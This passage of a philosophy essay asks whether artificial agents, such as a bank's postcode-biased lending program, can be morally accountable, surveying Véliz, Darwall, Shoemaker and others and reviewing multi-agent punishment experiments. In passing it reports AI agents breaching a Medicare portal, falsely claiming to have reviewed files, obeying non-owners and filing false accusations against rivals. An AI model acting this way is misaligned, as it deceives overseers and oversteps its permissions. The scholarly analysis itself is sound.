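OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal, but Jason Kwon answered the Australian committee's questions about it. A bank could likewise answer for its lending program by having staff explain a refusal to the applicant and by paying for any mistake. For the program to be accountable in its own right, it would itself have to owe the applicant an explanation, and the judgment and remedy would have to apply to it as well as to the bank. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, describe a near consensus that machines cannot be moral agents, although the philosophers they quote give different reasons.

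### Is it enough to cause the harm?

Floridi and Sanders, who compared artificial agents to dogs, disagree with the consensus. They define an agent as morally accountable for an action if it is the source of that action and the action causes moral good or evil. To be responsible as well, the agent must have the right intentional states. By this definition, the lending program is accountable if it wrongs the applicant by refusing her because of her postcode, regardless of what goes on inside it. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* recommends this "mind-less morality" because it lets us avoid the question of whether machines have mental states or feelings.

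This definition helps engineers find what to repair. But as the examples of the drone pilot and the new minister show, someone can cause an outcome without having to answer for it, or have to answer for an outcome they did not cause.

Brey (2014) offers a better term, "moral factors", for artefacts that affect moral outcomes, and he studies them as parts of larger networks of people and things. The lending program is clearly a moral factor, but calling it one does not suggest that it owes anyone an explanation.

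### Does accountability require feeling?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be accountable because they are not sentient, which for her means at least being able to feel pleasure and pain. She borrows the idea of a zombie from the philosophy of mind, where it is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and break promises like the rest of us, without ever feeling sympathy or remorse. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble such creatures in some of the tasks they perform. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

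1. An accountable agent must be able to recognise other people's moral claims and act on them.
2. To do this, it must understand what it is like to be harmed, and care about it.
3. Only a sentient being can understand or care about this.
4. We have no good evidence that algorithms are sentient.
5. So we have no good reason to regard algorithms as accountable.

The first premise is close to Darwall's view. The second is harder to accept. Véliz imagines a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the woman's reason when it moves. But a zombie that could not grasp this reason might still grasp Darwall's second-personal one, that the woman has the authority to tell people to get off her foot. Many obligations also don't involve pain. A supplier's agent doesn't need to know what disappointment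 feels like to work out that a buyer who has paid for 200 sensors is entitled to them.

Véliz's argument about caring is stronger. Following Hume, she holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. She writes that for an algorithm that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks that without emotional investment all our options would be "on an equal footing".

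Choice does not require feeling, since a chess program ranks moves without feeling anything. The program's lack of feeling more plausibly means that nothing can matter to it. But people often hold to account officials who care about their pensions and not at all about the public. Such an official can still explain his actions truthfully, and the public can judge his explanation. His concern for his pension is important mainly because it gives the public some power over him, so feeling may matter more for sanctions than for explanations.

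Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, because people can only programme it. This was easier to believe in 2021 than it is now, because a language model's answer often changes when a user points out a consideration in ordinary words, even though nobody has changed the program. Véliz could reply that the words work as an instruction and not as a reason. That may be right, but she would need a way to distinguish the two without assuming that only sentient beings respond to reasons.

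Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, criticises a related argument he calls the Organic View. On this view, machines are not sentient, so nobody can owe them moral concern, and only something that can be owed moral concern can be a moral agent. Tollon rejects the last step. Most people accept that we have obligations to infants who have none to us, and he sees no reason why something could not have obligations to us when we have none to it.

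Tollon also argues that we should not make inner experience a condition of moral agency, because we cannot observe it in anyone, human or machine. This argument is less convincing, because other people have brains and evolutionary histories like ours, which is good evidence that they feel roughly what we do. A language model's statements about its feelings are much weaker evidence, since it learned to write from text by people who have feelings. But Tollon is right about the practical difficulty. An inquiry into the loan could never examine the decision itself if it first had to establish whether the lending program was sentient.

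### Does a designed agent have a will of its own?

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots would not be responsible even if they had every capacity that moral agency requires. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. Imagine two people with the same values and the same ability to reflect on them. One developed these values over a lifetime, while the other got them last night from someone who secretly brainwashed her. Many people would hold only the first responsible for acting on them. The argument about robots can be put like this:

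1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous if others gave it its values in a way that bypassed its own judgment.
3. Engineers give robots their values in this way.
4. So robots are not morally responsible.

Another version of the argument treats design as covert manipulation. Suppose Xavier wants Yusuf to harm Zoe. If Xavier only limits what Yusuf can do, Yusuf may still be responsible for what he picks from the remaining options. But if Xavier secretly changes Yusuf's desires so that Yusuf can't conceive of doing anything but harming Zoe, Yusuf isn't responsible, even though he does what he wants. On this view, a machine's design resembles the second case because it determines what the machine aims at and how it chooses.

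Making some of the machine's choices random, or letting it rewrite its own rules, would not free it from its designers' decisions. Engineers would still have decided which options the random process selects from, and the machine would judge its new rules by standards that came from the original design.

People do not choose their genes or their upbringing either. A defender of the argument can answer that parents and teachers leave a child considerable room to form her own judgment, whereas a design leaves a machine none. But then the argument depends on how tightly the design controls the machine, and a very general design might leave enough room for responsibility. It is hard to say where a language model falls on this scale, because its developers choose the training text and reward some kinds of answer but do not write the rules it follows.

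The comparison with manipulation also fits badly with the responsibility gap. Xavier knows what he wants and arranges for Yusuf to do it. But nobody at the bank, or at the company that trained its model, wanted the program to refuse people because of their postcodes. Makers resemble a manipulator less as their machine's behaviour becomes harder for them to foresee.

This doesn't show that the program is autonomous. If a brain injury had changed Yusuf's desires, no one would have manipulated him, but he would not clearly be more responsible than if someone had. Hakli and Mäkelä's version avoids this problem better, because it concerns where the agent's values came from and doesn't require anyone to have intended the result.

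Even if one of these arguments is sound, it mainly concerns blame. We can ask a brainwashed person why she did something, and her answer may reveal the brainwashing that excuses her. Unlike her, a machine with the same excuse for everything it ever did would give us no point in judging it, but there could still be a point in asking it what happened.

Hakli and Mäkelä also consider whether people and machines could together form a "hybrid agent", with the machine bearing part of the responsibility. They argue that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either. This seems right about blame, because if the program is unfit to bear any blame, involving a loan officer doesn't make it fit to bear part of it.

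### Can a machine give a reason?

Giving an account mostly means giving reasons, and Sparrow and Flenady doubt that a machine can give any. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of assertion. In this theory, someone who asserts that a wire is pure copper also commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium, and she must be ready to defend what she said. Brandom contrasts her with a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't understand that a fire would be a reason to grab his favourite toy and run, so he can't really mean what he says.

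Sparrow and Flenady combine this theory with the consensus about machines:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their output is not testimony.

If they are right, the program's explanation gives the applicant no reason to believe anything until someone at the bank accepts responsibility for it. Cranefield and Oren's proposal would then be an incomplete account of accountability, because only people could take responsibility for the reports the robots produce.

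The argument cannot show that machines are not accountable, however, because its second premise already assumes most of that conclusion. Sparrow and Flenady defend the premise separately, drawing on Wittgenstein. They argue that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse and if punishing them makes sense. We rely on people's faces and tones of voice to distinguish remorse from irritation at the consequences, and Sparrow and Flenady ask what it would mean for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They concede that this defence is controversial and say that their larger argument does not need it. The defence would also need to explain why companies are different, since a company has no face either and people regularly hold companies responsible.

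The conclusion about reasons for belief is too strong. A reliable thermometer's reading is a good reason to believe that it is cold, even though the thermometer asserts nothing. Likewise, if the program gives the applicant's debts as the reason for refusing her, and a test shows that changing her debts would have changed the decision, she has good evidence about why it refused her. But no speaker has to defend the explanation if she disputes it, which is a serious omission for accountability.

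In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies Brandom's theory to language models and concludes that they have no standing to make commitments, however capable they become. He discusses an experiment in which a researcher inserted the representation of a concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model reported it. The model could sometimes do so, but was highly unreliable. Fenoglio argues that better results would not give the model standing, because making a commitment requires occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge what you say, impose sanctions and stop taking your word. On his view, a system's behaviour alone cannot show that it occupies such a position.

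This is a good reason not to treat an accurate self-report as a promise. But if a commitment depends on a position within a practice, people might be able to create that position. For example, an online marketplace could let buyers challenge an agent's reports, and could exclude the agent after three false ones. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems that position. If they could, capability would matter after all, because giving the position to a thermostat would be pointless.

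*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, by Muhammad, describes Brandom as holding that a speaker who gives a reason can lose her entitlement to it when contradictions appear, and that how she repairs or withdraws her claim binds her afterwards. Muhammad applies this standard to one short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

A single answer is not enough to test whether a repair is binding. Chatbots readily concede a mistake when a user points one out, but a chatbot without memory starts the next conversation with no record of it. If the lending program admits to the applicant that her postcode was a bad reason to refuse her, then refuses her neighbour for the same reason an hour later, the admission did not commit it to anything.

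### Is a robot that follows the rules responsible?

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues, by contrast, that some robots could be responsible agents and members of the moral community, though not necessarily with the rights of a sentient being. Gogoshin follows Strawson in defining a responsible agent as a fitting target of praise and blame. The paper then argues that because we cannot see anyone's reasons, we praise and blame people according to whether they comply with moral norms, which some robots could do reliably.

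To support the second step, Gogoshin describes someone who promised to help a friend move but stayed at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. He already knew that promises matter, and his friend's resentment gives him an unpleasant experience to avoid next time. Gogoshin concludes that blame trains people to behave well without ensuring that they do so for moral reasons. If we required moral reasons, we would have to exclude many people who now count as responsible.

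Gogoshin is right that the usual standard is often too high for human beings, but our accountability practices do not respond only to behaviour. If Tom breaks his promise to help Stephanie move because he is in hospital, his absence looks the same to her as if he had stayed in bed, but she has nothing to resent once she finds out why. Gogoshin might say that Tom is more likely to keep his next promise if he missed this one because he was in hospital. That could be true, but if Stephanie resented Tom, it would be for how he treated her, not for how likely he is to keep future promises.

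It is also unclear how many robots could meet the standard. Véliz points out that a rule is only a substitute for the moral reason behind it. A robot programmed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but it would still go wrong in the next case they had not thought of. Language models do not depend on such explicit rules and handle this example easily. But they do not yet reliably follow a simple norm of honesty, as shown by the agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file.

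Accountability begins when an agent may have broken a rule, so to judge whether a robot can be accountable, we need to know how it would respond to a complaint, not whether it has followed rules in the past. Gogoshin recognises that robots are not sensitive to blame in the way most people are, and proposes other accountability structures for robots and for people who also lack this sensitivity. But if these structures have to do everything that blame normally does, it is less clear that robots are fitting targets of our existing practices.

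### Which practices could fit a machine?

We can accept some of these practices and reject others. Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, which concern different features of an agent. He uses "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean responsibility that depends on an agent's regard for other people. The table applies his distinction to the lending program.

| Shoemaker's term | What we assess | Question about the program | Does the practice fit? |
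|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The agent's character | Does it regularly disfavour certain postcodes? | Mostly, because tests can reveal a stable tendency |
| Answerability | The agent's judgment about reasons | Why did it give the postcode more weight than her income? | Partly, if its stated reasons are the ones that made the difference |
| Accountability | The agent's regard for others | Did it take her interests seriously? | Doubtful, because it may have no attitude to her at all |

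In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) uses Shoemaker's account to argue that machines can be responsible in some of these ways, even if not in all. He acknowledges that this differs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people. The division is sensible, because the applicant can call the program biased and ask it for its reasons without having to think that it bears her ill will.

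It makes much less sense for her to resent or forgive the program. The program could display an apology, but the words alone would not amount to accepting blame.

The first row is also complicated because the bank can replace its model overnight, while a person's character usually changes slowly. If the new model has no tendency to disfavour any postcode, the bank can truthfully say that its program is no longer biased. It would be strange for the new model to explain the old one's character, but people can still ask the bank about it.

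### Can it recognise a legitimate demand?

According to Darwall, an agent can have obligations only if it can recognise a demand as legitimate and act because of it. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, turn this requirement into conditions for corporations. They begin with David Dao, a doctor who was seriously injured in 2017 when he was dragged off a United Airlines flight. United first blamed him, which made people even angrier. In being angry at the company, people assumed that it could understand a complaint and respond to it properly.

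An agent must meet three conditions to be a moral agent on this account:

- Attitude: other people can form attitudes such as resentment towards it;
- Address: they can start a dialogue with it by expressing these attitudes;
- Authority: it can recognise the authority that they have over it.

Morrison and colleagues do not decide whether any corporation meets all three conditions. They separate the conditions partly because of psychopaths. People form strong attitudes towards psychopaths and can talk to them about what they did. But moral reasons do not motivate psychopaths, so some philosophers place them outside the moral community.

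A language-model agent easily meets the Address condition, at least if address means ordinary dialogue. It replies to a complaint within seconds, whereas a corporation may take weeks. The Attitude condition is less certain. People get angry at chatbots, but this may not be resentment, since people can also be angry at a storm without resenting it. Whether resentment of a chatbot is appropriate depends largely on whether the chatbot meets the Authority condition.

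We can test part of that condition. Suppose the applicant and a stranger both ask the program, in the same words, to delete the applicant's file. Only the applicant is entitled to this, so the program should respond to them differently. We could then give the stranger her written authorisation, or tell the program that a court has ordered the bank to keep the file. If its responses change accordingly, even in cases unlike those in its training, the program can distinguish legitimate demands from others.

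To find out whether it acts *because* a demand is legitimate, we would also have to vary its other incentives, for example by telling it that deleting the file would cost the bank money or that nobody would check. We have little reason to expect good results, given the agents that obeyed non-owners and the models that dropped their announcements for a higher payoff.

An agent that passed such tests would have something that works like recognition of authority. Darwall could still ask for more, because he thinks that someone who acknowledges a complaint must be able to blame himself, and no experiment on the program's responses would clearly show that it could. But if the program consistently put the applicant's legitimate demands ahead of the bank's profits, it would treat her claims better than many people do. It would then be hard to justify excluding it from the practice of giving accounts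 just because we were unsure whether it felt guilty.

### Where does the comparison with corporations fail?

Companies are counterexamples to several of the arguments above. As far as we know, a company has no feelings. Its founders designed it for a purpose, and it has no face to show remorse. If companies can be accountable anyway, none of these features alone can rule out accountability for machines.

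The philosopher Christian List develops the comparison between corporations and artificial agents. As Gogoshin summarises him, a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgments about its options, get the information those judgments require, and control what it does. A corporation can meet the first condition through its compliance department or an ethics committee. List sees no reason in principle why an artificial agent could not have an equivalent, such as a component that reviews every refusal before the lending program sends it.

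Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, also accepts that states and other organisations can be moral agents, but she argues that present machines lack the "reflexive autonomy" this requires. On her account, a moral agent can evaluate its reasons for acting and act on the result. An agent need not resemble a human being to meet this standard, which leaves open the possibility that future machines might meet it.

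The most important difference between companies and machines is that companies have human members. When people complained about United, its employees could read the complaints, feel ashamed and argue for a new policy. Members can even change the purpose the founders gave the company. The bank's engineers can change the lending program, but they are not part of it as directors are part of a company. If the applicant's complaint persuades an engineer, it has persuaded someone at the bank, not the program. Véliz could therefore accept that companies are accountable and say that their accountability depends on their members' sentience.

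A company also has property, so it can pay compensation. Its legal identity stays the same when its staff change, so the applicant can sue the same bank next year. The lending program has neither, and because the bank may be running a thousand copies of it, it is unclear whether the copy that refused her, all of the copies or the underlying model would owe her an explanation.

Legislators could change some of this by requiring each agent to have a registered identity and an insurance fund, and by specifying which copies share its obligations. But the bank or its customers would have to pay into the fund, so they would bear the cost of the program's mistakes. Registration would make compensation easier to collect, but it would not enable the program to recognise a claim.

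The fourth difference is in the ability to keep promises about the future. United's board can adopt a rule against removing seated passengers and instruct its staff to follow it. If the lending program promises never to consider postcodes again, it usually can't make this true of its other conversations, let alone its next version, because only the bank can make that change.

Erskine warns that people may misplace responsibility in war by assuming that machines are already moral agents. A bank can be tempted to make the same mistake about a program it uses. Véliz fears that if we blame algorithms, the people who design and use them will escape blame and become more reckless. This is a strong reason never to let the program's accountability replace the bank's, but it doesn't show that the program could not be accountable too.

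### Do retraining and shutdown hold an agent accountable?

Suppose the bank's engineers read the log, find that the program relied on postcodes and retrain it. The applicant gets her loan and the program stops making this mistake. These are good remedies, but the engineers have treated the program much as they would a faulty lift. They didn't ask it to justify itself, and the remedies didn't depend on whether it understood the complaint. The bank may be accounting to the applicant for its own conduct, but it is only controlling the program.

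In a different process, the program would take part in its own correction. The applicant would tell the program why her postcode was irrelevant, the program would explain its decision, and someone with authority would judge the explanation. The program would then have to apply the judgment to later applicants. This process would include all three phases of accountability, and the complaint would bring about the change. It would require memory that lasts between conversations and some power to revise how the program makes decisions.

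The bank has good reasons not to give a program that much power. Fraudsters could submit persuasive complaints to make the program approve bad loans. A safer arrangement would let the program propose changes to its rules but require a human to approve them, although the program would then be less accountable in its own right.

Véliz calls the punishment of robots "mere staging". Locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because only a being that values freedom can suffer from losing it. Sparrow and Flenady likewise connect punishment with suffering, and ask how we could tell whether a machine was suffering.

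But a fine can affect a company that feels nothing, because the company needs money to pursue its aims. Tigard also notes this comparison. An artificial agent that pursues a goal might similarly have something to lose. For instance, a marketplace could suspend a trading agent that lied about its deliveries, preventing further trades. The suspension could deter such lies if the agent anticipated it and changed its behaviour.

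Telling a language-model agent about the suspension might have this effect, but doing so would be hard to distinguish from giving the agent another instruction. If telling it about the marketplace's penalties works no better than telling it to "report deliveries truthfully", the threat adds nothing. Suspending one copy of the agent may also have no effect on the others, which have no memory of it. Tigard cautions that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

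Sanctioning an agent effectively doesn't necessarily mean holding it responsible. Morrison and colleagues imagine that John feels it would be useful to resent Jane, who has a severe cognitive impairment. On Darwall's view, whatever John feels for this reason is not resentment, because the benefits of resenting Jane are not evidence that she is responsible. Similarly, if scolding a chatbot improved its answers, that would be a good reason to scold it, but not a reason to think it deserved scolding. A defence of machine accountability therefore can't rest entirely on the good results of treating machines as accountable.

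Tollon holds that an agent can be responsible whether or not anyone can punish it. This is surely right about people, since a murderer who dies before his trial was still responsible for the murder. But an account-taker usually wants a remedy as well as a correct judgment about who was responsible, and for now principals carry out most of the remedies that work on artificial agents.

Shutting an agent down can interfere with the inquiry. If the bank deleted its lending program as a punishment the day after the refusal, without keeping a copy, nobody could run the application again with a different postcode. The deletion would not harm the program, as far as we know, but it would deprive the applicant of the best way to find out why the program refused her.

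## Can anyone be accountable to an artificial agent?

In the sensor contract, the buyer's agent could notice the missed deadline, demand an explanation from the supplier's agent and collect the 240 euros without involving anyone at the buyer's company. The buyer's agent would then be doing nearly everything an account-taker does, but it is less clear that the supplier would owe it anything.

Chopra and Singh would say that no one can owe a program anything, because they allow only people and organisations as creditors. In their view, standing to complain comes from a legitimate expectation. For example, a patient can legitimately expect a hospital to keep her health records private, so she can demand an explanation if they leak. An app on her phone might discover the leak and send the complaint, but she is still the one whose privacy the hospital failed to protect.

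The sensor contract supports this answer. If the buyer deleted its purchasing agent on Saturday, the supplier would still owe the refund, and the buyer could send another agent to collect it. When a human creditor dies, her claims have to pass to someone else, but nothing has to pass from the deleted agent because the claim always belonged to the buyer.

Cranefield and Oren want artificial agents to demand accounts as well as give them. In their earthquake scenario, however, the operator and the supervisor who question the robots are both human, so no robot calls another to account.

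The two views conflict less than they seem to, because someone can demand an account without being owed one. Chopra and Singh address who is owed an account, while Cranefield and Oren address who asks for it and what happens next.

### Whose claim is it?

An agent that demands an account may hold its own claim, exercise someone else's, or enforce a rule on behalf of a group. These roles differ in what the agent may give up and in what happens if the agent disappears.

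| Role | Example | What the agent may give up | If the agent disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a claim of its own | The supplier owes the refund to the agent itself | The refund | The claim ends, or somebody inherits it |
| Exercising someone else's claim | The buyer's agent asks for the buyer's refund | Only what the buyer lets it give up | The buyer still has the claim |
| Enforcing a rule for a group | A marketplace's agent suspends suppliers after three late deliveries | The suspension, if the marketplace allows it, but not the buyer's refund | The rule still applies |

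Artificial agents can clearly exercise claims by delegation, but the other party needs to know how far the delegation goes. Chopra and Singh give the example of a radiologist who lets a junior colleague issue diagnoses after routine examinations, but not for a patient with a suspected tumour. A buyer could let its agent waive refunds of up to 50 euros. If the supplier's agent then persuaded the buyer's agent to waive the full 240 euros, the buyer would object that its agent had no power to do so, and the supplier could reply that it had no way of knowing about the limit. This could easily happen, since some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested did what strangers asked.

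The buyer cannot record this limit as a power that it grants to its agent, because software is not a party to norms on Chopra and Singh's approach. But it can make a commitment to the supplier:

C(buyer, supplier, buyer's agent waives a refund of at most €50, buyer treats the refund as waived)

The supplier then knows which waivers it can rely on. If the buyer demands the money anyway, the supplier has a complaint against the buyer.

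Delegation could also produce too many demands. People often don't bother to start an inquiry because it takes time, but an agent could send a thousand demands in a minute with almost no effort from its principal. A marketplace might have to limit how often an agent can demand an account, or charge for demands that turn out to be groundless.

### Control without interests

Whether an artificial agent could hold a claim of its own depends on what makes someone a claim-holder. Under the control theory, a claim belongs to whoever controls the duty, and under the interest theory, it belongs to someone whose well-being is a sufficient reason for the duty. An artificial agent could be able to demand or waive a duty but have no well-being to protect, the reverse of an infant, who has well-being but can do neither.

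The control theory and the interest theory both make the buyer the creditor in the case of the buyer's agent, because the buyer can overrule the agent and has the interest in being paid. The theories disagree about a fund whose founder has handed all decisions to an agent and given up any power to overrule it. The agent lends a company 10,000 euros, and only the agent can demand repayment, extend the deadline or cancel the debt. The control theory implies that the company owes the money to the agent. The interest theory implies that the company owes it to the people the fund is supposed to benefit, because an agent without interests cannot be the creditor. If the fund is not meant to benefit anyone, it is hard to say who the creditor is under the interest theory.

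Companies hold claims without feeling anything, which makes them an apparent counterexample to the interest theory. An interest theorist can answer that a company's claims protect its owners, staff and customers. The fund's agent has no members whose interests it could represent in this way.

The law could still name the agent as the creditor, just as the rules of chess gave Thompson's enslaved Scythian claims against his master. A court could then hear the agent's complaint. It is much more doubtful that the company would wrong the agent by keeping the money. We normally respect a promisee's control over a promise because having a say in what others do matters to her. If nothing matters to the agent, this reason does not apply. The interest theory therefore gives the more convincing answer about moral claims, though its answer would change if an agent turned out to have interests.

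### Holding users to norms

An agent without claims of its own might still hold people to account. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, propose that AI assistants should support their users only on condition that the users behave acceptably. They take friendship as their model. Friends hold each other to norms of self-care, for instance by speaking up when one of them drinks too much. They also expect respect from each other, and they may intervene if one of them is abusive to a service worker. An assistant could respond to violations of such norms in three ways:

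- distancing: it becomes more neutral or gives only basic help, for example when a user is offensive;
- disengaging: it refuses a request, for example for advice on cheating in an exam;
- discouraging: it tries to make the user reconsider, for example when he asks how to carry out an acid attack.

The assistant's response should be proportionate to how serious and clear the violation is, and it should generally try milder options first. Lange and colleagues do not specify the norms, which they think depend on culture and context.

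One objection is that nobody gave the assistant standing to hold users to account. A friend's standing comes from a relationship in which you can also hold her to account. But the assistant doesn't need such standing for some parts of the proposal. If a user wants a pornographic deepfake of someone he knows, the claim belongs to the person he wants to depict. The assistant can refuse without having a claim of its own, just as a locksmith can refuse to help a burglar he has no relationship with.

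Rudeness is a harder case, because a user does not wrong an assistant by insulting it if the assistant has no claim to respect. Lange and colleagues fear that someone who can abuse an assistant without consequences will start to treat people the same way, but they do not assume that the abuse wrongs the assistant. The risk they describe would give the people around the user a reason to object, but those people have not asked the assistant to object for them. The developer can set conditions for using its product, as a café can ask rude customers to leave. That gives the assistant the standing of a business's representative, which is much more limited than a friend's.

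The other objection is that the developer is being paternalistic. This has no force against refusing to make the deepfake, which protects someone other than the user. It is a serious objection to enforcing norms of self-care. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging is more paternalistic than the other responses, and they leave open how to balance protection against autonomy. A friend who mentions your drinking knows you, and you can tell her to mind her own business. A developer would apply the same idea of healthy drinking to millions of strangers, perhaps partly to avoid bad publicity. (Three of the four authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, so their employer would be among those choosing the norms.)

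A user can remove most of this objection by asking for the supervision himself. Someone who has given up alcohol might tell his assistant to challenge him whenever he plans an evening in a pub. He has then given the assistant standing to challenge him, and he can withdraw that standing.

Distancing also has problems. Lange and colleagues hold that people are accountable only for violations they are responsible for, but one of their examples for distancing is a user who shows signs of unhealthy attachment to the assistant. A lonely person may not be responsible for becoming attached, and sudden coolness could hurt them. Lange and colleagues do recommend gentle transitions and brief explanations where possible.

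More importantly, their conception of accountability consists of evaluating and sanctioning people, and does not require anyone to hear the user's explanation. The person asking about acid attacks might be a novelist. Distancing is one of the milder responses, but it is the hardest to contest, because a user who gets shorter and cooler answers may never realise that the assistant has judged him. After a refusal, he at least knows there is something to dispute. The proposal would be closer to accountability in Bovens's sense if the assistant first asked the user for his reasons, except where a lie could lead to serious harm.

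### Agents that punish one another

Researchers have mostly used the public goods game to study sanctions between artificial agents. In this game, players decide how many of their tokens to put into a shared pool. When people play it repeatedly, contributions usually decline, but they rise if players can pay to punish one another.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. The tokens in a group's pool grew by 60% before its members split them equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment that the researchers based their design on.

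| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

All the models preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people preferred punishments. GPT-4o earned the most per round although it almost never punished anyone. The models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less on average than the others, and o1-mini often contributed nothing. All these models are now out of date. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the threat of punishment kept contributions up, because a model that likes to cooperate may both contribute more and prefer the group with sanctions.

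*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested the effect of punishment more directly by running the game with and without it. Twelve open-weight models played in groups of four for ten rounds. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option to punish lowered final contributions, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. This may be partly because there was little free-riding to deter, since most of the models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start when punishment was unavailable.

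*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) is a working draft about a single family of older models. In its experiments, punishment lowered final contributions at all six model sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens out of 20, whereas in people it raised them by about 12 tokens. At three of the sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which is the opposite of enforcing a norm of contributing. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, but contributions still did not rise.

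Despite these results, punishment may sometimes work between language-model agents. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents punished one another early on and the group then kept up higher contributions without further punishment.

Agents may also prefer to leave punishment to someone else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have. In 30 runs they proposed many penalties, but never a rule under which an agent would pay to punish another. They always left enforcement to an overseer or the simulation software. People often do the same by leaving fines to officials.

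### False accusations

Another problem with enforcing a rule for a group is that agents can use the procedure against their competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that advertised products on social media, chatbots that competed for users, and fishing companies that shared a lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and the simplest scheme removed every reported agent.

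In each simulation, the researchers made half the agents "bad" by either telling them to win at all costs or training them on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code and wrong medical advice. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports, although nobody had taught them to. The scheme removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

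The same kind of agent reported mostly accurately in the fishing simulation. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting served the agent's own interest, because overfishing by others reduced its catch. This is a practical reason to give standing to anyone a breach affects, but doing so is not a sufficient safeguard. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports about fishing too.

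In the scheme that worked most consistently, a small language model checks accusations, and each agent has a reputation that depends on its earlier reports:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that the checker confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. With k = 3, an agent with two confirmed and two rejected reports has a reputation of 4/14, or about 0.29. The checker looks at an accusation only when the reputations of the agents making it add up to at least 2/3, so a check would require three reports from agents with that record. Each further false report counts more heavily than the previous one, so an agent can't make up for regular lies with occasional true reports.

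This scheme came first or second at separating rule-breakers from other agents in 11 of 12 settings. The simplest scheme did worse than random removal in five of them.

### Were the agents holding one another to account?

The agents in these experiments mostly just punished one another. Those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* had to write a justification for every decision, but they could not read one another's justifications or send messages. Their names also changed every round, so an agent that lost three tokens could not ask who had taken them or why. Teo's agents could punish one another only anonymously.

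Ye and Steinhardt's improved schemes come closer, because they apply published rules and use a checker that checks the evidence and considers the reporter's reasons for the accusation. But the accused agent gets no chance to reply before it is removed, so there is no debating phase.

Explanations matter because they can change the right response. Chopra and Singh describe a patient who trusts her doctor less after he misses an appointment. If she learns he was treating an emergency patient, she may trust him more than before. An account-taker that sees only the missed appointment cannot make this distinction.

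A modified public goods game could test whether artificial agents hold one another to account. In some rounds, the software running the game would secretly take a few agents' tokens, leaving them nothing to contribute, and everyone could exchange messages before punishing. Agents that were holding one another to account would ask low contributors for their reasons and spare those that had lost their tokens. They would also check the software's record, so that an agent could not escape punishment by falsely claiming to have lost its tokens.

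## Should accountability be a core requirement for artificial moral agents?

An agent that asks others for their reasons before punishing them has a useful ability, but it doesn't follow that every artificial moral agent must be able to give or demand accounts. Someone who calls accountability a core requirement for such agents could mean any of three things:

- a claim about meaning: nothing counts as a moral agent unless it is accountable;
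- a claim about design: engineers who build a machine to make moral decisions should also build it to explain them and to respond when others judge them;
- a claim about deployment: nobody should put such a machine to work unless the people it affects can get an explanation and a remedy from someone.

Someone can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others. A philosopher who accepts only the claim about meaning might conclude that the bank's lending program is not a moral agent, and then judge it by its error rate like any other equipment. An engineer could accept only the claim about design, because a program that explains its decisions is easier to repair. He might call any machine that makes moral judgments a moral agent, and see no need for a complaints office for a program that advises him on charities. A regulator who accepts only the claim about deployment would let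 the bank use a program that doesn't explain its decisions, provided the bank's staff could find out why the program refused an applicant and reverse the refusal.

### Does "moral agent" mean "accountable agent"?

The philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that it does, and he draws a conclusion about machines from it:

1. A moral agent is something that has moral duties.
2. Anything that has moral duties is accountable for its behaviour under them.
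3. Only a conscious being can be accountable, because it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame.
4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

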